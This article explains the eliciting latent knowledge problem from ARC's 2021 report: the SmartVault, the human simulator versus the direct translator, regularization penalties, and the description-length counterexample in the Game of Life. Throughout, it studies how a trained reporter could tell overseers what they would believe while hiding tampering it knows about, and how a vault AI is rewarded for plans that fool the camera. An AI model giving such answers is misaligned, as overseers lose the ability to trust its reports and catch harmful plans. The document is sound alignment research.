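# Speed, simplicity and consistency penalties for eliciting latent knowledge, and the counterexamples to them

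## Two reporters that pass the same training

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including things that its human trainers cannot check. The knowledge is "latent" because the system uses it internally, for instance to forecast what a camera will record, but does not output it. A solution would be a training method that produces truthful answers to plain questions whenever the system knows the answer. One family of proposed methods adds a penalty to the training objective so that answering honestly scores better than giving answers that merely sound right to people, because ordinary training scores the two equally.

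The problem in its present form goes back to Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC announced it on 14 December 2021 in a post, *ARC's first technical report*, which described the core difficulty as mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human's. Christiano, Cotra and Xu credited earlier work on ontology identification, the problem of carrying a goal over from one model of the world (an "ontology") to another. The first write-up they knew of was de Blanc (2011), *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. De Blanc's example is an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it is no longer clear what the goal means. They also credited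 work on the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) observed that people care about things they infer but never see directly, such as the happiness of strangers, and asked what those things correspond to in the world or in another agent's model.

### The SmartVault

The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the actuators well enough to protect the diamond, so an AI system operates them. The system's central component is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate forecast footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks through many action sequences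 for one whose footage rates well. People only have to judge the outcome, so they don't need to understand the actions, which may be too complicated to follow.

But they judge only the footage, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a good replica, or feeds the camera a false picture, earns the same rating as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. Scott Alexander (2022) gives a simpler version in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, where the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. He stresses that the thief need not have outwitted the AI system. Training rewards whatever leads to a good rating, including helping the thief with the photograph.

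Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible for the owner to install more cameras, but they don't want to rely on this. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat any set of sensors, even one that includes a human guard, because the system could incapacitate him and forge his report. An owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from his own security system is also in an unnecessarily dangerous position.

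Christiano and colleagues look for the missing information inside the predictor. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of the diamond *because* a photograph will be hanging in front of the lens. Then something in its latent state, the internal values from which it computes the forecast, must reflect the photograph. The predictor "knows" about the tampering in the sense that some feature of its computation tracks the tampering, and the forecast is accurate because it does. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge and work with cases in which hardly anyone would dispute the word. If the owner could get this one fact out of the latent state, he would not need to understand the trick, because a truthful "no" to "Is the diamond in the room?" is reason enough to reject the plan.

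The question can still be answered even when humans can't understand how the theft was done. In the discussion beneath *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra described a robber using new technology that nobody could explain to the owner with reasonable effort. The owner still understands what it means for the diamond to be gone.

To get the answer out, the trainers attach a reporter, an added model that reads the latent state and answers questions. Write $x$ for the footage before the vault acts, $a$ for the actions, $y$ for the footage afterwards and $z$ for the latent state. In training, a person looks at $x$, $a$ and $y$ and poses a question $q$; the reporter $r$ answers it from $z$; and the person scores the answer with a loss $\ell$, which is zero for a good answer. Training adjusts the reporter to make the average loss small:

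$$L(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell\big(x, a, y, q, r(q,z)\big)\,\big]$$

The reporter reads $z$. The person who scores it does not, and this asymmetry is the source of the trouble.

People would often label the hard questions wrongly, so the obvious first strategy is to train the reporter on easy ones. A weak AI runs the vault, so that a person can follow everything that happens. It may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only clumsily, in ways that anyone would notice. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly here will still do so when a stronger system makes the plans. This is reasonable because the predictor has already worked out what is going on, and using that knowledge might well be the most natural way to answer.

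### One question, two ways of answering it

To see how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net. This is a model made of variables, arrows showing which depend on which, and probabilities for each variable given the ones it depends on. A toy net for the vault might have three variables: whether the diamond is there, whether a photograph covers the lens, and what the camera shows, which depends on the other two. Inference means calculating how likely the unobserved variables are to take each value, given the observed ones.

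In an invented set of 1,000 attempted robberies, the diamond stays put 900 times, a thief takes it in plain view 99 times, and a thief takes it once while a photograph of the diamond hides the theft. The screen then shows a diamond 901 times, and the diamond is really there in 900 of them. A person who sees it on the screen should therefore be about 99.9% confident that it is safe. This reasoning is sound, but a competent tamperer exploits it.

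The predictor in ARC's test case fixes $x$ and $a$ in its own, much larger net and infers everything else, including the later footage. The human fixes $x$, $a$ and $y$ in the human net, infers the rest, and answers from whichever variables bear on the question. Nobody supposes that a trained neural network is this tidy, but the assumption is coherent and possible, which is all that ARC's method requires of a test case. It would also be odd for a training strategy to work on messy predictors and fail on a tidy one. Christiano and colleagues expect messiness to make honest reporting harder, if anything, though it may change the model size at which problems start.

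Suppose the question is "Is the diamond in the room?" Suppose also that the predictor's net has a variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point, but no variable for the diamond. The human net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

In an ordinary attempt, a robber breaks in, the vault stops him, and the footage shows the diamond on its pedestal. One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond, checks which human category its location falls under, gets "inside the vault", and answers yes. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, extracts only the footage and the actions from the latent state, feeds them into a copy of the human net, and runs the inference that a person would run. It also gets "inside the vault"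 and answers yes.

In another attempt, an incomprehensible sequence of actions ends with a photograph over the lens and the robber walking off with the diamond. The footage looks the same as before, with a diamond on a pedestal. The direct translator finds the diamond inside the robber's pack and answers no. The human simulator calculates that a person watching the footage would be almost certain the diamond was safe, and answers yes. It has correctly computed what a person *would* believe on seeing the footage, but the owner wanted to know what a person *should* believe. A search procedure that uses this reporter's answers is still rewarded for finding plans that fool people.

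Both reporters give the same answers on the training set. It contains ordinary attempts, where both say yes, and clumsy tampering, where the photograph hangs visibly askew and both say no, as a person watching would. The trainers chose these questions because people answer them correctly, so what a person would conclude always matches the truth, and both reporters have $L(r) = 0$. Adding more questions of the same kind would leave both losses at zero. Since the loss doesn't distinguish the reporters, gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce the loss, may produce either one.

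All this assumes flawless labels. If the person marks three answers in ten thousand wrongly, the human simulator reproduces the three mistakes and keeps its perfect score, while the direct translator loses points for its three correct answers. Alexander makes the same point with rules. After one mistake, "tell the truth" no longer fits the list of approved answers, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does. Some earlier writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, had put more weight on this problem than ARC does. Christiano and colleagues set it aside because they see several ways of reducing or tolerating errors, such as counting an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better, or training an AI critic to point out how the person's judgement might be mistaken. They have no comparable remedy for the tie between the two reporters, which would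 remain even with perfect labels.

### Better data, better simulators

It might help to replace the spectator as labeller with a trusted human who operates the vault, tries to fool the spectators, and then says what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, but the spectator happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and believes the footage. A reporter that simulates this spectator now gives the wrong answer and is penalized. But a stronger simulator, doing the best inference that the human net allows, could check all hundred and find number 9. It would err only where the predictor had missed the trick, and the direct translator would err there too, so training would again fail to distinguish the two. To separate them, an attack would have to use something missing from the human net, such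 as an obscure fact about transistors that lets innocuous-looking operations corrupt the camera's memory. No human operator can deliberately plan such an attack, so the training set has no reliable supply of them.

The next step is to enlarge the human net by using AI assistants to speed up science until the operator understands transistors too. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that schemes for keeping these assistants honest all work. They object that gradient descent builds whatever predicts well, while science improves the human model by steps that people understand, and there is no guarantee that both reach the same knowledge with the same amount of compute. A successor to AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, might take much less compute to train than a system that could explain *why* a protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that adds only a little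 to the compute needed to train the system without it. Within that limit, some of the predictor's knowledge may stay out of human reach, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed human the available compute can produce will pass every training question. Christiano and colleagues concede that a good argument that groups of people can learn whatever gradient descent can learn would undermine the counterexample, but they did not know of one.

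Imitative generalization, a more radical proposal, closes the gap by having people adopt the machine's model. A search looks for the change to the human net that would let people, with AI help, make the best predictions. The human then adopts that change and uses it to label the data. Christiano and colleagues again suppose that the technique works and find a counterexample. The best-predicting net may not use variables like "diamond" and "robber", or may use them with different meanings. Someone who had adopted that net could predict the footage very well without knowing how to say whether the diamond was in the room.

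This is ontology mismatch, which the report illustrates with Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules based on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor's latent state is a probability distribution over possible cell-by-cell histories of the grid. The people in this world see only counts of live cells over large blocks, and they think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size five that travels diagonally. To estimate the probability that such an object is at a given place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all histories in which the corresponding cell pattern appears there. The human simulator works out the counts that people would see and infers objects from them as people would. The mismatch in this example is clean because each object is a definite pattern of cells. Christiano and colleagues find clean physical mismatches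 useful to think about but not very likely. They worry far more about networks whose internal workings correspond to no human concept at any level of abstraction.

One might find the right translation by requiring the two models to behave alike. De Blanc tried something similar on a small example, in which an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five. De Blanc searched for the mapping between the two models that best preserved both the effects of moving and what the agent would see. The best result in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

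De Blanc's agent can see the ends of its corridor, however, while tampering is designed so that nobody can see it. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, a reader proposed a more general measure of how similarly two states behave. A reply described a state in which the camera is wired to a box that simulates the human's own model of a safe vault. No measure of this type can distinguish that state from safety. The reader answered that if a predictor treats the two states alike from then on, it has no knowledge of the difference left to elicit. The response was that the knowledge lay in the reasoning about how the tampering would come about. That seems right for the vault, where the aim is to catch the plan before the search procedure picks it.

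People might still be able to inspect an alien net and recognise which parts of it stand for diamonds. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of a simulation in which we live. Writing the code might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but matching it to tables and chairs might take only a few years, and the right match might be obvious once found. They take this possibility seriously, but they have no account of how anyone would tell the right correspondence from a wrong one for an arbitrary net. Searching for a correspondence that merely fits the labels amounts to training a reporter on easy questions again, and the human simulator is still among the solutions.

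So each improvement to the data means the bad reporter has to simulate a more capable human, but none supplies a question on which that reporter must do worse than the direct translator. This is an argument from possible cases, not a proof. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the call for entries to its 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center allowed that someone might find a way to make the loss computationally hard to game. But it suspected that better data would not be enough, and that the loss would need a term that depends on the model's structure. If two reporters give the same answers throughout training, the loss has to distinguish them by something else, most obviously how each reporter arrives at its answers.

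## How to add a penalty and judge whether it works

To make the training loss depend on how a reporter works, the trainers add a term to it. Write $R(r)$ for the penalty on a reporter $r$, a number that depends on its parameters or on the computation it performs, and $\lambda$ for a positive number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. Training then minimizes

$$L_\lambda(r) = L(r) + \lambda R(r)$$

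where $L(r)$ is the average loss on the answers, as before. Christiano and colleagues wrote the procedure out in pseudocode with $\lambda = 0.1$. At each step the program draws one episode from the data, a person poses a question that she thinks has an unambiguous answer, the reporter answers it, and the program adds $\lambda$ times the penalty to the person's score. The penalty could be as simple as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, or the time the reporter takes to answer.

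When the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, $L$ cancels and only the penalty separates them:

$$L_\lambda(\text{simulator}) - L_\lambda(\text{translator}) = \lambda\,\big[R(\text{simulator}) - R(\text{translator})\big]$$

So if training finds the minimum, it selects the reporter with the lower penalty for any positive $\lambda$. The hard part is finding an $R$ that is lower for the direct translator.

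Christiano and colleagues expect realistic regularization to rule out some bad reporters, such as one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana". This makes sense because the exception adds complexity to the reporter without improving its performance in training. The human simulator has no such useless part for a penalty to remove.

### Label errors and the choice of λ

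Mistakes in the labels break the tie in the simulator's favour. If they make its answer loss lower by some amount $\varepsilon$, the translator still wins when

$$\lambda\,\big[R(\text{simulator}) - R(\text{translator})\big] > \varepsilon$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the simulator's penalty is 0.02 higher than the translator's (an invented figure). The translator then has the lower total loss as long as its loss before the penalty is less than $0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$ above the simulator's. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, this allows fewer than two mislabelled answers per thousand. Three in ten thousand would add only 0.0003 to the translator's loss, but five in a thousand would add 0.005, and the simulator would have the lower total.

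The trainers could raise $\lambda$ to 0.3, which widens the margin to 0.006. But a large $\lambda$ also favours reporters whose penalty is small because they do nothing useful. For example, a third reporter might answer yes to every question. If the approved answer is no in 5% of cases, its answer loss is 0.05, and its penalty is close to zero because it never reads the latent state. The figures below, also invented, are for a training set with one mislabelled answer per thousand.

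| Reporter | Answer loss $L$ | Penalty $R$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.01$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.0040 | **0.031** | 0.091 |
| Human simulator | 0 | 0.32 | **0.0032** | 0.032 | 0.096 |
| Always says yes | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0501 | 0.051 | **0.053** |

The direct translator wins only for $\lambda$ between 0.05 and about 0.17. With five mislabelled answers per thousand, it would beat the simulator only if $\lambda$ were above 0.25, and the reporter that always outputs yes only if $\lambda$ were below about 0.16, so no $\lambda$ would select it.

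Christiano and colleagues put label errors second because any penalty that favours the translator on perfect data also tolerates some errors, and nobody can say how many until such a penalty is found. They report no experiments on their ideas for keeping $\varepsilon$ small.

Forgiving scoring, which penalizes only clearly worse answers, works badly for probabilistic answers. If the diamond stays in the room, "10% likely to stay" may not be clearly worse than "90% likely to stay". Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the reporter a random sample from the predictor's distribution over latent states. Each sample describes one definite course of events, in which the diamond either is in the room or isn't, and the trainers can recover a probability by counting answers over many samples.

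If an AI critic challenged their judgements, people would often decline to give a verdict. That does no harm as long as they are still confident in enough cases. Christiano and colleagues think the critic's job is fairly easy for a system that can predict both what will happen and what people will conclude. They admit that a sophisticated enough critic might be able to talk people into doubting anything, and they rely on other methods to keep it honest.

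Needing less data helps too. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the reporter, the trainers can accept an error rate well below one in 10,000. But the method used to reduce the data must not favour the simulator. Sharing parameters with the predictor would help the reporter learn faster, but it might also give it a ready-made model of human beings. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the reporter will need a lot of data anyway, because the problem is hardest when the direct translator is complicated.

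If the trainers need a billion examples without a single error, taking extreme care over each one may be too expensive. But if a handful of examples determine which of the two reporters training produces, those examples must have an unusual influence on the reporter's answers in situations where the two disagree. The trainers could use the gradient of the loss to look for these examples, then relabel or discard them.

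### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues judge a training strategy with a game in which a builder proposes strategies and a breaker looks for cases where they fail.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as a particular penalty.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which specifies how the predictor works and how the people who label the data reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in this case.
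4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is implausible, either by asking for details until a contradiction appears or by showing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder can usually revise the desired reporter, perhaps with ideas borrowed from the bad one, and after that needs a new strategy.

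For a penalty, the fourth step comes down to an inequality. The breaker needs a bad reporter $b$ with

$$L_\lambda(b) \le L_\lambda(\text{translator})$$

The breaker needs only a tie, and the builder has to move first. After the builder proposes $R$, the breaker can choose how large the predictor is, how large the human's model is and how the two relate, so showing that the penalty favours honesty with one convenient predictor isn't enough. In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center advised entrants to construct at least one concrete case that contained all the known difficulties, and to confirm that their penalty favoured the direct translator there.

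Under the same rules, the breaker can try to defeat almost any strategy by supposing that the model chooses its output to minimize whatever loss the builder wrote down. The builder must then explain why training would not produce such a model, or why the strategy works even if it does.

Neither player has to spell everything out at first. A round usually starts with a broad idea, and the breaker tries to defeat every version of it at once. If that is difficult, the builder adds details to give the breaker a specific proposal to attack. But both players must be able to be more precise when asked, just as a mathematician who writes an informal proof believes she could formalize it. When a vague counterexample is hard to make precise, Christiano and colleagues take this as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far.

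The researchers hope to end up with either a strategy that seems to work on paper, and so is ready for experiments, or a test case where every strategy they can think of fails, which makes them doubt that the problem has a solution.

### What the breaker must show, and what the builder may spend

To win, the breaker must show that the model gave an unambiguously bad answer despite knowing better. The model must first understand the question, which it does if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about diamonds and rooms. The answer must also be plainly wrong about something in the world that people can easily grasp. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original is a good test case. Replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years is a poor one, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is robbery.

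Finally, the model must have latent knowledge that the answer is wrong. The usual evidence is that its predictor correctly predicts the consequences of an event while its reporter answers that the event did not happen. Suppose that whenever a photograph slides over the lens, the camera flickers in a way that means nothing to a person. A predictor that forecasts the flicker, and would have done worse had there been no photograph, is using information about the photograph that contradicts its reporter's answer.

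Christiano and colleagues call this the narrow version of the problem, and they use several border cases to explain what it covers. An AI that thinks in terms of physical fields may have no notion of a chair staying the same chair. But if somebody replaced the chair with a lookalike at 7:05, it would still be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. They would not accept a counterexample about miasma, the bad air once blamed for disease, because the concept is too inaccurate to support unambiguous answers. A builder can always argue that the model didn't "really know", and human judgement has to settle the matter. They would regard a strategy as significant progress if it were good enough for this to be the main dispute.

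A strategy can also fail by making the system perform worse, run more slowly or take too much computation to train. Christiano and colleagues compare it with an "unaligned benchmark", the system that someone would train without trying to make its answers honest. The new system must do the original task about as well, run in about the same time, and take only a little more computation to train. They don't quantify "a little", but ideally the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation needed for the benchmark. If the new system doesn't meet these requirements, somebody may have a strong incentive to build the unaligned one instead. The limit on training computation restricts the choice of penalty as well as the choice of data, because some penalties require the trainers to fit a second predictor alongside the first.

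### The dispute over the worst case

Under the worst-case standard, a single plausible case of failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a strategy. Christiano and colleagues adopt this standard mainly because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. A method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail very quickly once they can, perhaps without clear warning.

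They also think the worst case may be easier to work on, because they can try many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. In an earlier post, *My research methodology*, Christiano pointed out that an algorithm that must work everywhere must also work in simple or extreme toy cases, which are easier to reason about. He added that considering a very wide range of failures gives a method a good chance of working even if nobody knows what future AI will look like or how quickly it will advance.

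Christiano and colleagues concede that real networks are messier than Bayes nets, and that this could delay a method's failure until the AI is larger. In their simplified example, a method that works for Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might keep working for a messy AI of up to a trillion, because most of the AI's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world. They also tried other simple test cases, including predictors that reason by logical deduction, and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them. These cases show that the failures are not peculiar to Bayes nets, but they provide little evidence of how often the failures would occur.

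The more serious objection is that such situations, as the Alignment Research Center itself wrote, "may or may not come up in practice". Optimists can hope that training on easy questions will produce honest reporters, or that weaker, safer systems will help people solve the problem before it becomes acute. Christiano and colleagues consider these hopes plausible but would prefer a method that doesn't depend on them.

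One participant in the 2022 prize contest later found ARC's reasons for focusing on the worst case unconvincing. The participant thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much each reduces the chance of disaster, and asked whether ARC would ever say that a proposal raised the chance of getting a direct translator by, for instance, 2%. The participant also asked what ARC would do if it expected very powerful AI within two years and still had no worst-case solution.

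A critic in a later online discussion of the builder–breaker game worried that it leads researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are considering only a small and contorted set of possible solutions. The critic thought they discard simple training methods too early, instead of running experiments to find out when a model learns to imitate its evaluators. A defender of the game replied that the builder is free to answer with an experiment, or to argue only that failure is improbable, and that the breaker's "what if" was never a prediction. The critic largely accepted this and said the problem was how people tend to play the game. They still disagreed about how much researchers can learn about far more capable models from experiments on present ones. Someone who thinks they can learn a great deal has less reason to insist on the worst case.

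The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since done some of its work to an average-case standard. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account of its agenda, describes a guiding conjecture that a network's typical output can be estimated from its weights at least as well as by running the network on random samples, on average over random networks of a given design. But this is a different problem from training an honest reporter, so it doesn't amount to a retraction.

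Even in 2021, Christiano and colleagues saw a use for penalties that fail in the worst case. Given a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reported tampering. They would take even one alarming answer seriously, because a reporter that does well in training and fails later is most likely to fail by saying what a person would have said. This only makes sense if nobody has trained the reporters to be alarming or to disagree for the sake of it. But the approach would let trainers use a penalty that favours the direct translator in only some cases.

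## Penalizing description length

The most obvious thing to penalize is a reporter's description length, the number of bits or parameters needed to specify it. Christiano and colleagues had an intuitive reason to expect this to favour honesty. The human simulator has to contain the human net, including every probability that links one variable to another, and a method of inference. The direct translator only needs a function for each human concept that finds it in the predictor's latent state. It can leave out the relationships between concepts because the predictor has already predicted what happens.

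Christiano had set out the comparison more formally in an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*. There, a model of the world consists of a set of possible histories $s$, a probability distribution $P$ over them, and a map $O$ from each history to what an observer would see. The human has one such model and the AI has another, with histories $s'$, distribution $P'$ and map $O'$. Write $\omega$ for the observations and $\text{Answer}$ for the function that turns beliefs about human-style histories into an answer to a question $q$. The human simulator outputs

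$$\text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

and the direct translator outputs

$$\text{Answer}\big(q,\; c\,(P'(s' \mid O'(s')=\omega))\big)$$

where $c$ is the correspondence between the two models. In the vault, $c$ would take a history of what occupies each point in space and return a history with a diamond and a robber in it.

Both reporters need $\text{Answer}$, and the predictor has already calculated the distribution over $s'$. If bars stand for length in bits, and if reading the footage off the latent state takes very few of them, the difference in penalty is roughly

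$$R(\text{simulator}) - R(\text{translator}) \approx |P| + |O| + |\text{inference}| - |c|$$

So the penalty favours the direct translator if the correspondence is shorter than the human model plus the procedure for reasoning in it.

### Measuring length in practice

Nobody can compute the shortest description of a trained network, so trainers use stand-ins. One is weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero at each training step. Another is early stopping, which ends training before the parameters have moved far from their starting values. In their pseudocode, Christiano and colleagues used the squared norm, the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters.

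The squared norm of a network's weights is only a rough measure of description length, because two networks that compute the same thing can have different norms. If a signal passes through two weights in a row, weights of 1 and 1 have the same effect as weights of 10 and 0.1, but the sums of squares are 2 and 100.01. Christiano and colleagues say that the squared norm is probably not the most realistic choice and that trainers would have to account for the network's architecture. They left these details open because they expected essentially every version to fail for the same reason.

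They also considered a narrower version, in which the trainers build a separate reporter for each kind of question. One reporter might only say which locations contain diamonds, or even answer a single fixed question. This shortens the direct translator, which now needs the functions for just a few concepts. The human simulator shrinks much less, because it needs the whole human model to answer any question well. A person who sees a diamond on the screen has to weigh the chance that it is real against the chance of a replica, a photograph or a hacked camera, and a reporter that imitates her has to do the same.

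Even a reporter for one question could be useful. Once the trainers trusted it, they could train a general reporter and require it to agree with the narrow one wherever their subjects overlapped.

### How the translator outgrows the simulator

The counterexample works because the breaker can choose the predictor. The length of the human simulator depends only on the human model, so it doesn't grow with the predictor. The direct translator has to connect the human's concepts to the predictor's variables, which can take more bits as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on how many. If the predictor is large enough, $|c|$ exceeds the length of the human model, and the penalty selects the human simulator. Increasing $\lambda$ makes this worse, because it multiplies a difference in length that now favors the human simulator.

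They illustrate this with a predictor that models the world using low-level physics and a question about how many people are in a room. If the predictor's basic variables describe rigid bodies, the translator needs a function that recognises people as arrangements of rigid bodies. If the variables describe molecules, it must also recognise rigid bodies as arrangements of molecules, and it needs further steps for atoms and then for fields. The simulator stays the same in every case, because it copies the data labeller's model of people in rooms, which doesn't depend on the predictor's variables.

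Christiano and colleagues admit that the example isn't particularly realistic and that nobody could extend it indefinitely, because the physical world has finite complexity. But they think other mismatches between the two models could also lengthen the translation. The inner workings of existing neural networks already look complicated enough that translating them might take a very long description, even if it is possible.

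### The comparison in the Game of Life

To make the argument precise, Christiano and colleagues applied it to the Game of Life, where the predictor tracks individual cells and people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. People explain these counts with a short list of object types. Two are catch-all categories, "active" for anything that grows and shrinks at random and "stable" for anything that stays still. The other five are specific kinds of object, labelled A to E. An E, for example, has size 13 and moves along a row or column. People also believe that an active region turns stable in 10% of steps, decays into an A in 5%, and emits an E in 0.1%.

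The human simulator has to store all of these beliefs, while the direct translator has to store the cell pattern that makes up each object. Christiano and colleagues assume that everything else is short, including the code that checks for a pattern at a given place and the code that extracts the counts. The translator does well under this penalty when objects are this small. The glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally, fits into a three-by-three square, so nine bits are enough to record one of its shapes.

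But the breaker can make the objects larger. The number 13 takes 4 bits to write in binary, and 13 million takes only 24, so a person who believes in a much larger E needs only a slightly longer model. Her beliefs about how the E moves and where it comes from can stay the same. The translator has to store every cell of the larger pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. Christiano and colleagues expect the length of the human model to grow more slowly.

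Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator takes 1,000,000 bits, ignoring its slight growth, and that people recognise 20 kinds of object, each with an incompressible pattern of $n$ cells at one bit per cell. The translator then needs $20n$ bits and is longer than the simulator once $n$ exceeds 50,000. If the trainers build a reporter for questions about just one kind of object, the translator needs $n$ bits and is longer once $n$ exceeds 1,000,000.

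| Cells per pattern | Human simulator (bits) | Translator for 20 patterns (bits) | Translator for one pattern (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

So the narrower question delays the failure by a factor of 20 but doesn't prevent it, because the breaker can choose any $n$. These sizes aren't unusually large for the example, since a pattern of 50,000 cells covers a twentieth of one of the blocks that people see, and a pattern of a million cells fills one block. The delay would be shorter if the narrow simulator could drop some of the human model. It might not need every belief about A and B to answer questions about E alone, though it would still have to decide whether a change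 in the counts came from an E or from an active region.

The argument depends on the assumption that nobody can compress the patterns. If a large object consisted of one small unit repeated many times, the translator could store the unit and a rule for repeating it, and would hardly grow. But it is easy to construct stable patterns that are hard to compress. A two-by-two square of live cells never changes, and such squares don't disturb one another if they are at least two cells apart. One can therefore divide an area into four-by-four slots and toss a coin for each slot to decide whether to put a square in it. This gives one bit for every 16 cells, so with 20 such patterns the translator would become the longer reporter once $n$ exceeded 800,000.

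It is less clear why people who see only counts would have a concept for one such arrangement and not for everything that looks the same to them. If their concept covered any motionless object of a certain size, a short rule might be enough for the translator. Christiano and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that each familiar object is a precise pattern of cells. The worst-case standard allows this assumption, but it doesn't settle how often real concepts would need such a long rule to translate.

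*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier draft of the example, shows the harm the shorter reporter could do in this world. The draft distinguishes "still life", which doesn't change, from "soup", which changes constantly. To check whether a distant area is empty, the inhabitants send a glider through it and see whether it comes out the other side. They protect the glider with thick walls of still life, because soup might knock it off course. An adversary then converts part of a wall into a special soup that regulates its own cell count to look exactly like still life. The direct translator reports the soup, which gives the inhabitants reason to distrust what they learn from the glider, but the human simulator reports that the wall is intact.

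The draft counts bits in a way that penalizes the translator much more. It assumes that a system has to learn the human model anyway to answer questions posed in human terms. The simulator then needs only a few extra bits to combine two models the system already has, while the translator needs extra bits for the whole correspondence between them. This assumption seems too strong for simple questions. To report that a region is soup, the translator needs a definition of soup, but not a model of how often people expect soup to produce gliders. Christiano and colleagues dropped the assumption in their later version, but the translator could still be longer than the simulator.

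### Whether the simulator would grow too

One reader of ARC's report doubted that the simulator would stay the same size. If the trainers have already used AI assistants to improve the data, the simulator has to imitate a person who has learned as much from those assistants as the available compute allows. A larger predictor comes with a larger compute budget, which also allows better assistants. The person they teach should therefore have a more complex model of the world, so the simulator should get longer along with the translator.

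One of the report's authors agreed that something like this happens but doubted it would be enough. There may be a fixed limit to the complexity of the best model that humans can reach by doing science, however good their assistants are. The assistants would also probably share most of their parameters with the predictor, since training many separate ones would cost too much, so they would add little to the simulator's complexity. The author did not hold these views strongly, and thought the trainers had a better chance of making the simulator's task harder to compute than of making it longer to describe.

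With the invented numbers, assistance that tripled the human model to 3,000,000 bits would raise the threshold for 20 patterns from 50,000 cells to 150,000. The penalty would be safe at every size only if the human model kept growing as fast as the translation.

In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, Christiano had already considered a way to make the simulator's description length keep pace with that of the correspondence. AI helpers could design increasingly ingenious sensors, and a simulator would have to include everything those sensors might reveal. But even a very capable helper might only be able to build smaller and smaller cameras. The simulator could then use an upper bound on what the cameras can detect instead, which might be much shorter than the correspondence. Christiano also suspected that a simulator could leave out the details of the helpers by using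 itself as a model of them. He expected the approach either to succeed completely, with sensors that no attacker could fool, or to give the honest reporter only a modest, fixed advantage. He also found it odd to need physical sensors to extract information that the AI already has.

Another reader asked how the translation could be arbitrarily complex when the reporter reads the predictor's own state. The reader argued that if "knowing" something means using it to make better forecasts, the translator only has to decode the part of the predictor that improves its forecasts. A respondent from ARC accepted much of this, and said there is some hope that an honest reporter need not be more complex than that part of the predictor plus an amount that depends only on the human model. ARC was claiming only that the translator becomes arbitrarily complex as the predictor does.

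The counterexample works even if the translator is always a thousandth as long as the predictor. If the simulator is 1,000,000 bits long, the penalty favors it over the translator once the predictor is longer than a billion bits. A limit on the translator's length relative to the predictor doesn't prevent this, because the penalty compares the translator with the simulator. Such a limit does suggest that training a predictor and an honest reporter together need not take many more resources than training the predictor alone, so the failure lies in this particular penalty and doesn't show that honesty takes too many resources.

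The limit may hold even in the Game of Life, where the rules take only a few lines and a translator's patterns can be of any size. A predictor needs a probability distribution over starting positions as well as the rules. If large, complicated objects are common in its world, that distribution may have to contain much of the information that the translator needs.

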